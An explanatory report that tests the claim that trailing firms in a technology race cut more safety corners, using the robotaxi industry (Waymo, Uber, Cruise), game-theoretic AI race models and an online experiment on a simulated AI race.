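# Leaders and laggards in the robotaxi race: who cut safety corners, and what that says about AI race models

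## The robotaxi race and the claim about trailing firms

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driving it. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009. By early 2018, fifty manufacturers held permits to test them in California alone, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. As of December 2026, only a handful of firms carry passengers in the United States, and Waymo, formerly Google's project, is well ahead of the others.

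The robotaxi race is a natural test of the claim that trailing firms in a technology race cut more safety corners than the leader. The reasoning is that a trailing firm has less to lose from a disaster because its business is smaller. It also has more to gain from a gamble, since the safe route probably leads to second place, which may be worth little. People often read this claim into race models, which are mathematical games in which competitors trade safety for a better chance of finishing first. Some also apply it to the companies now building the most capable AI systems.

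The robotaxi record seems to fit the claim that trailing firms cut corners on safety, but it covers only three firms. Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), both trailed Waymo. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023. Both firms are out of the race, and the slow-moving Waymo leads it. Because everyone already knows these outcomes, it is easy to decide that a firm that crashed must have been "behind" and "cutting corners", so both terms need definitions that don't depend on who crashed.

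### Who entered and who left

*How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business* (Meyer, 2024) traces the history of Waymo, the leader, to X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects. Engineers there first designed a copilot system in which the car drove itself and the human took over when necessary. Google concluded that this was unsafe and abandoned it. In 2015 it began building a two-seat pod with no pedals or steering wheel. By 2017 the project had become Waymo, a separate business under Google's parent company, Alphabet, and that year it went back to fitting sensors to ordinary production cars.

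The two best-known trailing firms, Uber and GM, started late, but neither was short of money when it started. Uber, the ride-hailing company, set up its self-driving unit in 2015, six years after Google. GM entered a year later by buying Cruise, a start-up founded in 2013. Cruise later took money from investors including SoftBank, Honda, Microsoft and Walmart (CalChamber Alert, *State OKs Pilot Program to Test Driverless Rides*, 2021).

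Funding may also explain why some firms are more cautious than others. Pedro Pacheco, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Meyer that other self-driving companies might be tempted to move too fast to justify themselves to investors, while Waymo's ties to cash-rich Google let it grow cautiously. That explanation would hold even if Waymo were in third place. But Waymo has both the most patient owner and the lead, so it is hard to tell which of the two accounts for its caution.

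Uber gave up its self-driving effort in 2020, two years after the Tempe death, and handed the unit to Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, in return for a stake in that company. In August 2023 California let Cruise sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. After the dragging crash that October, regulators made Cruise suspend driverless operations there, and it soon halted them nationwide. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Apple had closed its own costly project that February, before it had tested any car on public roads without a human at the wheel. Apple was far behind and quit rather than take greater risks to catch up, which is a first hint that firms can respond to falling behind in different ways.

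TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) describes the companies still in the race at the start of December 2026. Waymo operates in 15 US cities. Tesla offers driverless rides in five cities in Texas and three in Florida. Zoox, which Amazon owns, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August. Motional, the self-driving company that Hyundai controls, started driverless rides there through Uber's app on December 2. Uber is back in the business, this time as a booking service for other companies' cars.

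### Regulators and the steps to paid service

Four agencies matter most.

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, collects reports of certain crashes under NHTSA's *Standing General Order* and can compel a recall, a formal notice that vehicles have a safety defect, which firms often fix with a software update.
- The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigates significant accidents, determines their probable causes and issues recommendations, but it cannot force a company to follow them.
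- The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants and suspends permits to test and deploy self-driving cars, and under rules it adopted in April 2026 it can also limit a firm's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather.
- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a firm may carry passengers in those cars and charge them, a power that the DMV's new rules leave untouched, as the law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

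These agencies regulate the automated driving system, which is the sensors and software that do the whole driving task on a given set of roads. A developer normally brings one to the public in three steps. It tests with a safety operator, a person in the car who must watch the road and take over when the system fails, then tests with nobody at the wheel, and then sells rides. California has made this order compulsory. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires 50,000 miles of testing in each of the first two steps for ordinary cars, and 500,000 for heavy trucks. These minimums came too late to bind Uber or Cruise, but the basic sequence is older. California has required a driver in test cars since September 2014 and has offered permits for driverless tests since April 2018.

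In the first step, nearly all the protection comes from the safety operator. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January 2026 draft of the testing rules, would require the operator to follow what the car is doing, be able to take control at once, and know the system's limits. The operator would also need a clean recent driving record and a course that includes practice in recovering from hazardous situations. Under the draft, the operator's training and experience must match the maturity of the software. A company can weaken this protection while keeping an operator in the car, and in ways a passer-by wouldn't notice, by shortening the course, lengthening shifts, or no longer checking whether the operator is looking at the road.

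Once the operator leaves, nobody on board can catch a mistake, so the firm relies on remote staff and preparation instead. The same draft calls for a communication link to the car, constant monitoring over a network with a backup, a plan for reaching a car that has stopped itself (including the number of responders, their locations and their response times), and written notice to local authorities. The precautions a firm can drop also change. It can hire too few remote staff, go driverless before its own tests show that the system is ready, or avoid difficult streets and bad weather when it collects test miles.

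For paid service, the DMV wants a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. After that, the main precaution is to expand slowly. A company with a permit wants more cars, longer hours, faster roads and new cities, and each extension puts the system into conditions where it has less of a record. The company can cut corners by expanding before it has enough evidence, or by telling regulators less than they need to know about what went wrong.

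Firms earn revenue only late in this sequence, which presumably adds to the temptation to hurry. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes test-stage programs in which a firm may carry members of the public but may not charge them. Zoox, for example, was still offering free rides in San Francisco in September 2026, a month after it began charging in Las Vegas, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

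### What counts as cutting a safety corner

A firm cuts a safety corner when it saves time or money by going without a precaution that its own staff considered necessary, its rules required or its rivals normally took. An example is a manager overruling the engineers to meet a launch date. The definition excludes a team that never imagined the hazard, though a court might still find that team negligent.

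Having weaker technology is different from cutting safety corners. If two companies train their operators the same way and wait for the same test results before each step, but one has software that is worse at recognizing cyclists, that company will have more close calls and need more time, but it has not cut corners. It cuts a corner if it sees the poor results and removes the operator on the leader's timetable anyway. The distinction is not sharp, because the precautions a car needs depend on how good the car is, so a trailing firm that copies the leader's schedule exactly may be taking a much bigger risk than the leader took.

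The appeal to rivals' practice is the weakest part of the definition. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla relies on cameras alone and on a single neural network that turns raw images into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues that better AI can't make up for inadequate sensing and that systems like Tesla's don't meet Waymo's safety bar. He may be right, but as Axios points out, the standards Waymo wants the whole industry to adopt also favor Waymo, which has driven 200 million driverless miles. If every departure from the leader's design counted as a cut corner, trailing firms would cut more corners by definition, leaving nothing to test. It seems fairer to treat the choice of sensors as a bet about technology, unless there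 is evidence that people inside the company thought the extra sensors were necessary and were overruled to save money or time.

A crash does not prove that a company cut corners on safety either. Two Waymo cars once ran into the same pickup truck in Phoenix while another vehicle was towing it, and Waymo recalled its software afterwards. The crashes showed that the software handled an unusual object badly. Showing that Waymo cut a corner would require further evidence, for example that an engineer had asked for tests with towed vehicles and a manager cancelled them to save a month. Meyer mentions the crashes among Waymo's setbacks but reports no such evidence.

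Likewise, a clean record over a few million miles is weak evidence of care. US drivers are involved in roughly 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a careless company's cars were ten times as deadly, they would cause an average of 0.25 deaths over 2 million miles, about the total that Cruise had reported in California by mid-2021. The company would have close to a four-in-five chance of killing nobody over that distance. Meyer leaves open whether Waymo avoided its rivals' worst accidents through better safeguards or "mere luck".

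That leaves internal evidence, such as memos, staffing decisions, test results and employee testimony. This evidence is lopsided, because serious crashes led investigators to go through the records of Uber and Cruise, while firms that stay out of trouble mostly keep their memos private. This difference in disclosure alone could explain some of the apparent difference in corner-cutting between the leader and the laggards.

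### Who is ahead

A leader is the firm ahead on a stated measure, and a laggard is a firm behind on it. There are three obvious measures for robotaxis.

- **Technical ability**, meaning how well the system drives and in what conditions. This is the measure closest to what people have in mind when they talk about a race, and the hardest to observe. For years outsiders relied on counts of disengagements, the moments when the safety operator or the system ends automated driving, but firms count them differently. California's 2026 rules shift the reporting toward system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking.
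- **First driverless service**, meaning who first carried the public with nobody at the wheel. Permits and launch dates make this easy to check, at least within one city.
- **Fleet size.** Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The count depends on which cars qualify. Tesla has hundreds of thousands of customers' cars on the road feeding it driving data, far more than Waymo has, but in 2024 every one of those cars still needed an attentive human driver.

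As of late 2026, Waymo leads on most versions of these measures. In San Francisco in 2022, different companies led on different measures. That February, both Waymo and Cruise received permission to charge for rides with a safety operator on board, but on different terms (CPUC, 2022). Cruise could run on selected San Francisco streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour, while Waymo could run in parts of two counties at any hour at up to 65 miles per hour. This suggests that Waymo had the more capable system, though a permit is only a rough guide to ability because it partly reflects what a company asked for.

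Four months later Cruise became the first company with California's permission to charge for rides with no one at the wheel. Waymo did not get a driverless pilot permit, which allows only free rides, until November 2022, and it could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. But Waymo had more experience nationally, having run a public driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix since 2020. So for more than a year before its worst crash, Cruise was behind Waymo in national experience and the likely quality of its system, but ahead in paid driverless service in the city where the crash happened. Explaining Cruise's conduct by its position in the race therefore requires specifying which of these measures is meant.

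## What race models predict for leaders and laggards

Race models give each competitor a single number for its capability, which avoids the problem of choosing a measure, but their predictions differ. In some models, the weakest competitor is the least careful. In others, it gives up, and most of the danger comes from two competitors that are nearly equal in capability. The predictions usually differ because of assumptions that short summaries leave out, such as whether competitors can see each other's progress and whether one that loses the race can still cause a disaster.

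### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that several later ones extend. In it, teams compete to build the first powerful AI, though the same mathematics would suit any technology in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows the team down, and the highest score wins.

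The winner's safety level is the probability that its technology works rather than causing a disaster, so a team that wins with safety 0.4 causes a disaster 60% of the time. The disaster is a shared hazard that harms every competitor, whoever causes it. A team gets 1 for its own success, 1 − e for a rival's success, and 0 for a disaster, where e is enmity, or how bad the team finds it that a rival wins. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

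Armstrong and his coauthors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but knows only that each rival's is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. With n teams, each chooses

safety = x / (en − e + 1)

with a ceiling of 1. For two teams and e = 1, the bottom of the fraction is 2, so a team with capability 0.8 chooses safety 0.4 and a team with capability 0.3 chooses 0.15. In this version, weaker teams do cut more corners.

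The reason is that safety only benefits a team that wins. If the maximum capability is 1, the team with capability 0.8 wins 80% of the time, so cutting its safety by 0.01 lowers its expected value by 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. The cut also lets it beat another 2% of possible rivals, and each extra win is worth 0.4, its chance of success, so it gains 0.008. The loss and gain are equal, so it has no reason to change its safety level. If the team with capability 0.3 chose safety 0.2, it would win only 20% of the time. A cut of 0.01 would then lose it 0.002 and gain it 0.004, so it would keep cutting until its safety reached 0.15. This formalizes the argument that a trailing firm has less to lose.

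Enmity and extra competitors make everyone less careful. If enmity falls to 0.5, the two teams' safety levels rise to about 0.53 and 0.2. With five teams instead of two, and enmity back at 1, the levels fall to 0.16 and 0.06.

But the reckless team in this version never does any damage, because it never wins. The stronger team scores 0.4 and the weaker team 0.15. The winner is very dangerous only when every team happens to be weak, so adding teams can sometimes lower the overall risk.

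When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety is instead its capability lead over the next team divided by e, again with a ceiling of 1. At e = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives safety 0.5 and a lead of 0.1 gives safety 0.1. If a leader is 0.1 ahead and sets its safety at 0.5, the second team can win by setting its own safety just below 0.4. That gives it almost a 40% chance of success, whereas losing would give it nothing. The leader has to cut its safety in response, and the undercutting ends only when the second team would need to drop every precaution just to draw level.

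So when teams can observe each other, a close rival makes the leader careless, however capable the leader is. Two excellent teams that are 0.1 apart in capability are as dangerous as two poor teams with the same gap. The model supports the claim that laggards are the problem only in the version where teams can't observe each other.

More information also usually raises the total risk. With two teams, e = 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if teams don't know even their own capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

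The model fits robotaxis badly in one important respect, because only the winner can cause a disaster in it. A trailing robotaxi firm can kill someone during testing, as Uber did, years before anyone wins. A disaster in the model also ruins every team equally, whereas Uber and Cruise bore most of the business consequences of their own crashes and Waymo carried on. Bearing those consequences should make a robotaxi firm more careful than a team in the model, unless it expects to lose the race anyway and has little else that a crash could damage.

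### Luck, secrecy and the loser's tests

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their competitors are two states racing for a military technology, and a state that is ahead by some margin in capability minus safety wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × margin))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a margin of 0.1, the state in front wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. In a race with low decisiveness, a state that drops a precaution hardly improves its chances, so it has little reason to do so. Risk is generally higher in more decisive races.

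It's hard to say how decisive the robotaxi race has been. Cruise failed despite its early lead in paid driverless rides in San Francisco, so that lead, at least, decided very little. But firms respond to how decisive they think a race is. An executive who believes that the first firm into a city will keep its customers for good has a reason to hurry, even if the belief is false.

Emery-Xu and his colleagues also work out how careful the laggard is when both sides know the gap. Armstrong's team didn't need to, because in their model the laggard always lost. As luck disappears, the laggard's safety approaches 1 − e times the leader's. At e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the laggard 0.4. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, they choose 0.2 and 0.1. The laggard is less careful than the leader at either gap, but both are more careful when the gap is wider. At e = 1,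 the laggard takes no precautions, whatever the gap.

Two claims therefore need separate tests. The first is that a laggard is less careful than the leader at the same moment, and the second is that a firm becomes less careful as it falls further behind. The model in which everyone knows the gap supports the first claim but contradicts the second for any enmity below 1.

Whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer depends on decisiveness. Rivals who can see the gap between them compete less when it is large but cut safety sharply when it is small. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that.

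A competitor's mistaken belief about its position can matter as much as its real position. One example is the American race with the Soviet Union to build intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed its own program. By 1961, when the Americans discovered that they had been the leader, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. The other three cases are the space race, in which a small and visible gap led to haste; South Africa's secret nuclear program, which didn't set off a race; and the states that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty knowing that they were far behind. These examples show how the theory works, but they aren't much of a test of it, since the people who built the model chose them.

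Robotaxi firms are somewhere between the public-information and private-information cases. They can look up one another's permits, launch dates and reported crashes, but not how well a rival's system drives, so Uber or Cruise could have overestimated or underestimated the gap to Waymo.

One extension of the model resembles the robotaxi industry more closely because the loser's tests can also contribute to a disaster. The winner's precautions account for between half and all of the overall safety, and the loser's account for the rest. If neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, each side's safety falls in proportion to the winner's share, so it halves when winner and loser count equally. A precaution slows a competitor just as much as before but protects it less, because the rival's tests may cause the disaster instead.

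The extension also changes which competitors are most dangerous. When each side knows only its own capability and enmity is below its maximum, moderately strong competitors are the riskiest, because weak ones become more careful now that their own tests can cause the disaster even if they lose. This weakens the case for the most common reading of Armstrong's formula in the situation that looks most like road testing. However, the extension still treats the disaster as equally bad for everyone, which isn't true of a single fatal crash.

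### Gambling and giving up

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when a state will deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, a state learns more by waiting, so the important choice is when to deploy. The decision to take the safety operator out of a car resembles this choice more than it resembles a one-off choice of safety level.

They find that a laggard gambles on the risky technology only if enmity is high and it is fairly close to the leader. If it is far behind, or enmity is moderate, it doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. Presumably a distant laggard holds back because even a reckless launch would leave it behind, while a close one has a real chance of getting ahead. If a close laggard draws level by ordinary progress, the shared risk falls because the laggard no longer has to gamble to compete.

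This conflicts with the version of Armstrong's model in which everyone knows everyone's capability. In that version, the race is most dangerous as the laggard closes the last of the gap, while in Stafford and colleagues' model, closing it makes the race safer when enmity is high. If Armstrong's version describes robotaxis better, Waymo should have been most careless when Cruise was closest. If Stafford and colleagues' model does, the worst behavior should come from a firm that is close behind the leader, and that firm should behave better if it catches up.

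Stafford and his coauthors also warn that when competitors aren't already deploying the riskiest technologies, research that makes those technologies safer may prompt them to deploy sooner. This can cancel or even reverse the safety benefit. For instance, a robotaxi firm might use a better simulator to go driverless six months earlier at the same level of risk.

Older research on patents suggests that a trailing firm may stop trying. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two firms that pay a fixed cost for every month of research. Experience raises a firm's monthly chance of making the discovery. The patent is valuable enough to cover the research of one firm working alone, but not of two firms that both keep going until one makes the discovery. A firm that starts even slightly earlier always has more experience, so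 it will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable whatever its rival does. The late starter foresees this and drops out immediately, even though it could have made the discovery first by luck.

A follower stays in the race if it has some chance of becoming the favorite. That can happen when research has separate stages and the follower might finish one first, or when the leader learns about the follower's progress late. Firms then compete hard while they are nearly level, but once one gets far enough ahead, the others quit. Robotaxi development has both features. The permit steps are separate stages, and Cruise overtook Waymo at one of them in California in 2022.

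Competitors who are far behind tend to stop trying, which economists now call the discouragement effect. In *Dynamic Contests*, Konrad (2010) finds it in contests including races, tugs-of-war and elimination tournaments, and uses it to explain why competitors often spend much less in total than the prize is worth. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) reports a laboratory test in which the effect was weaker than the theory predicts.

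There are exceptions in theory and in practice. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) cites a 2014 result by Gelder, in which a player who falls behind may fight much harder than the front-runner if the loser faces a severe penalty. A start-up that will run out of money if it comes second may be in that position. Doraszelski (2003) gives the example of the race to sequence the human genome, which Celera Genomics entered as the underdog in 1998. The publicly funded Human Genome Project responded by making its target date two years earlier, but by Doraszelski's account Celera still finished a draft first. The standard models of the time couldn't produce that pattern because the laggards in them either gave way or ignored the gap.

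The discouragement effect predicts how much effort a firm will make, but it doesn't directly predict how safe the firm will be. A firm that has lost hope of winning might close its program, as Apple did. It might also keep the program open on a smaller budget and spend less on safety operators. From outside, this would look like a reckless attempt to catch up, although the cause would be nearly the opposite. To tell the two apart, one would need to know whether the firm was spending more on faster development at the time.

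### Models from 2026

Several economists and philosophers published race models in 2026, mostly to find out when AI developers or governments would choose to slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which represents what researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed, g, slower than the firms' maximum. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk generally grows with the leader's distance past the threshold.

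In one equilibrium of the model, the follower always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance past the safety threshold and then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. If the threshold is too far behind for a pause to be worthwhile, the leader races forever. If the follower catches up while the threshold is close enough to wait for, both wait for it and then advance at its pace.

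Whether firms can sustain this restraint depends on the size of the risk. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed compared with keeping pace with safety, so if both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard, suitably averaged over a race, is lower than that figure, racing is worth the danger even for the two firms together, and they can't keep pace with safety permanently from a level start at the threshold. If a firm's rival never slows down, racing increases the firm's profit growth by (1 − g)α. When the hazard is higher than this second figure, a firm benefits from slowing down for a while even against such a rival, so constant racing by both firms isn't an equilibrium. Between the two figures, either racing or keeping pace with safety can persist, depending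 on what each firm expects of the other.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a hazard of 0.9 with a leader that starts slightly ahead. If its rival will race regardless, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing straight away. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. Both firms would have been better off pacing each other from a tie.

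In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower "always races", but this adds no danger while it is still behind, because the leader's capability alone determines the risk. A robotaxi firm can't catch up so harmlessly, because it has to put its own cars on public roads, where its mistakes can kill people. The model therefore predicts that followers will hurry, but it predicts harm only with an added assumption about road testing.

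*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, reaches a related result. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and again only the leader's technology creates the risk. If each firm instantly sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time.

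*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The catastrophe can be much worse than losing to a rival, a possibility that Armstrong's model excludes by capping enmity at 1. When the states are nearly level and don't fear catastrophe enough, both race, but if they fear it greatly, both pause. In another range, each prefers a joint pause but worries that the other will cheat.

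The remaining case, which Roussel and his coauthors call Subversion, comes closest to the usual story about Waymo and its rivals. The leader is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, so it pauses. The laggard sees a small chance to overtake it and races. This requires a gap of the right size. If precautions reduce capability one for one, as in Armstrong's model, racing is worth 0.15 points. With some luck, that might be enough against a leader roughly 0.15 ahead, but it would be useless to a state a full point behind. The laggard must also not fear the catastrophe too much. Roussel and his coauthors get this case partly by removing the intermediate safety levels, so that each side must either race or pause. Real robotaxi firms have plenty of intermediate options, such as keeping the operator but driving fewer miles.

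In another group of models, the number of competitors matters more than their order. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When more firms split the industry's resources, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. This explanation doesn't depend on any firm being behind. If it held for robotaxis, precautions should have been weakest around 2018, when fifty companies had California test permits, and should have improved as firms left. That prediction is only rough, because many of the fifty were never serious contenders and new investors kept adding money to the industry.

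*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives two reasons why developers rush. Each wants the commercial prize, and each considers only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. In the paper's illustrative example, three competing developers get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69. Most of the difference in risk comes from the prize. When one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so Waymo's caution wouldn't necessarily have made its rivals cautious. The second reason is weaker for robotaxis, since a firm whose car kills someone bears much of the commercial damage itself, but the prize alone may be enough to make firms rush.

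### Predictions for the robotaxi industry

Most of these models would fit a reckless firm in second place, so Uber and Cruise alone can't show which model is right. Firms that were far behind, and Waymo's behavior when a rival got close, would be more useful evidence. The table lists what to look for. None of the models is about robotaxis, so the last column is an interpretation of what each would predict for them.

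| Model | Close laggard | Distant laggard | Leader | What one would see in the robotaxi industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, each team knows only its own capability | Slightly less careful than the leader | Least careful | Most careful | Precautions get steadily weaker from Waymo down to the last firm |
| Armstrong and colleagues, all capabilities known | Forces the leader to cut safety | Puts little pressure on the leader | Careless if a rival is close, careful if not | Waymo drops precautions as Cruise approaches and restores them after Cruise leaves |
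| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Takes high risks if the gap is public | Takes high risks if the gap is secret, low risks if it is public | Cuts safety when it can see a close rival | Firms hurry after a rival's public launch, or when they wrongly think they are far behind |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, loser's tests also count | Among the riskiest if moderately strong | More careful, unless enmity is very high | Less careful than if only the winner's tests counted | The worst lapses occur at strong challengers, not at the weakest firms |
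| Stafford and colleagues | Gambles if enmity is high | Holds back | Faces less shared risk once the laggard draws level | A near rival removes the safety operator too early, while distant firms keep theirs |
| Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues; Konrad | Competes hard | Quits or spends less | Carries on with less competition | Distant firms close or sell their programs |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, pacing equilibrium | Races | Races | Pauses at a chosen distance past the safety threshold, unless safety is too far behind | Waymo holds back expansion while all its rivals speed up |
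| Roussel and colleagues | Races, and may do so against a leader that has paused | Gains little by racing | Races if nearly level, may pause with a moderate lead | Waymo slows down once it has a moderate lead, and its nearest rival doesn't |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Moves toward speed as more firms enter | Same | Same | Precautions are weakest when the field is most crowded, at Waymo as well as its rivals |
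| Gan | Slows only partly if one rival shows restraint | Same | Achieves little by slowing down alone | Waymo's caution has only a limited effect on other firms' schedules |

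## Experiments and contest records on taking risks when behind

Race models predict what a calculating competitor would do, while experiments and sports records show what people do when they fall behind. These records also cover thousands of decisions, whereas the robotaxi industry has only a handful of companies. Several studies find that competitors who are behind take more risks. However, the effect is usually small and often strongest among those close to the leader, and some studies find no effect or the opposite.

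### A technology race between pairs of people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the most direct test of the models in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each person to act as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

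Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the opponent did. But at the end of the race, the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

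This last rule gives trailing players a reason to choose Unsafe besides catching up. A player who is certain to lose earns more from Unsafe and can never suffer the setback. Trailing robotaxi firms can suffer setbacks, so the game fits them badly in the same way Armstrong's model does.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, and it didn't. They added the 10% group later, after seeing the early results. People in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but the difference isn't statistically significant in regressions that adjust for age, sex,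 nationality and appetite for risk. (One caption in the paper gives the direction of this difference the wrong way round.)

The findings about falling behind are exploratory: the researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed. They analyzed 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs, leaving out the first round of each race. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent choosing Unsafe in the previous round. Its coefficient in the two most detailed regressions was 0.640 (p = 0.001) and 0.607 (p = 0.002), where p is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect. A coefficient of 0.607 would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

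Even this result depends on the method. Some pairs chose Unsafe more than others throughout the race, which can look like copying in a regression that ignores differences between pairs. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance accounts for these differences, and in it the opponent's coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). But copying could itself have made the two players in a pair alike, so the smaller estimate isn't clearly better.

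The effect of race position depends on what both players did in the previous round. The table shows how a one-step lead changes the choices of a player who would choose Unsafe half the time in a level race. The percentages come from adding the coefficients in the two most detailed regressions, which differ only in whether they adjust for the player's choice in the first round.

| Choices in the last round | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead, no adjustment for first round | Same, with adjustment |
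|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 44% | 43% |
| Player chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | 49% | 48% |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | 55% | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 56% | 55% |

Being ahead made people more careful mainly after a round in which both had played Safe. The paper's title is based largely on this result, which is fragile. The coefficient is significant at the 5% level only with the adjustment for the first round (−0.296, p = 0.048). Without the adjustment it is −0.238 (p = 0.113), and in the regression planned in advance it is −0.286 (p = 0.064). A one-step lead is quite large in this game, since a player gains only half a step by choosing Unsafe while the opponent chooses Safe.

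Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern reversed, with leaders if anything slightly more likely than laggards to choose it again. The interaction between position and the player's last move has a coefficient of 0.466 (p = 0.011) with the adjustment and 0.448 (p = 0.016) without it, which more than cancels the effect of being ahead. Simpler regressions without the interactions give position a small positive coefficient, which would mean that leaders were a bit less careful overall, but this isn't significant at the 5% level either.

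The reversal probably occurs because Unsafe choices put people in the lead. Some players probably choose Unsafe whatever happens and tend to be ahead as a result, which makes it look as though being ahead causes Unsafe play. For the same reason, winners can have a worse safety record than losers even if everyone becomes more careful when ahead. Suppose Ann chooses Unsafe for six rounds and then, with a comfortable lead, Safe for three. Ben chooses Safe for six rounds and then Unsafe for three to catch up. Ann wins by 12 steps to 10.5, having chosen Unsafe twice as often as Ben.

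*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that shares both authors with the original experiment, reports that the real winners did choose Unsafe more often than the losers, by 16 percentage points. The same problem arises with companies. A firm that leads in driverless service may lead partly because it removed its safety operators early, so comparing whole company histories could make leaders look reckless even if falling behind does push firms to take risks. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give some players a head start at random, and this one didn't.

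Pham and colleagues also reconstructed a model that Fernández Domingos and Han had built to explain their results, in which players gradually imitate whichever strategies earn the most. At its main settings, the model predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% at 60%, and 2% at 90%. People actually played Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by assuming that players hardly respond to earnings, which makes play in the model mostly random. This is a reason to be cautious about precise predictions from any race model, even one built for the game people were playing.

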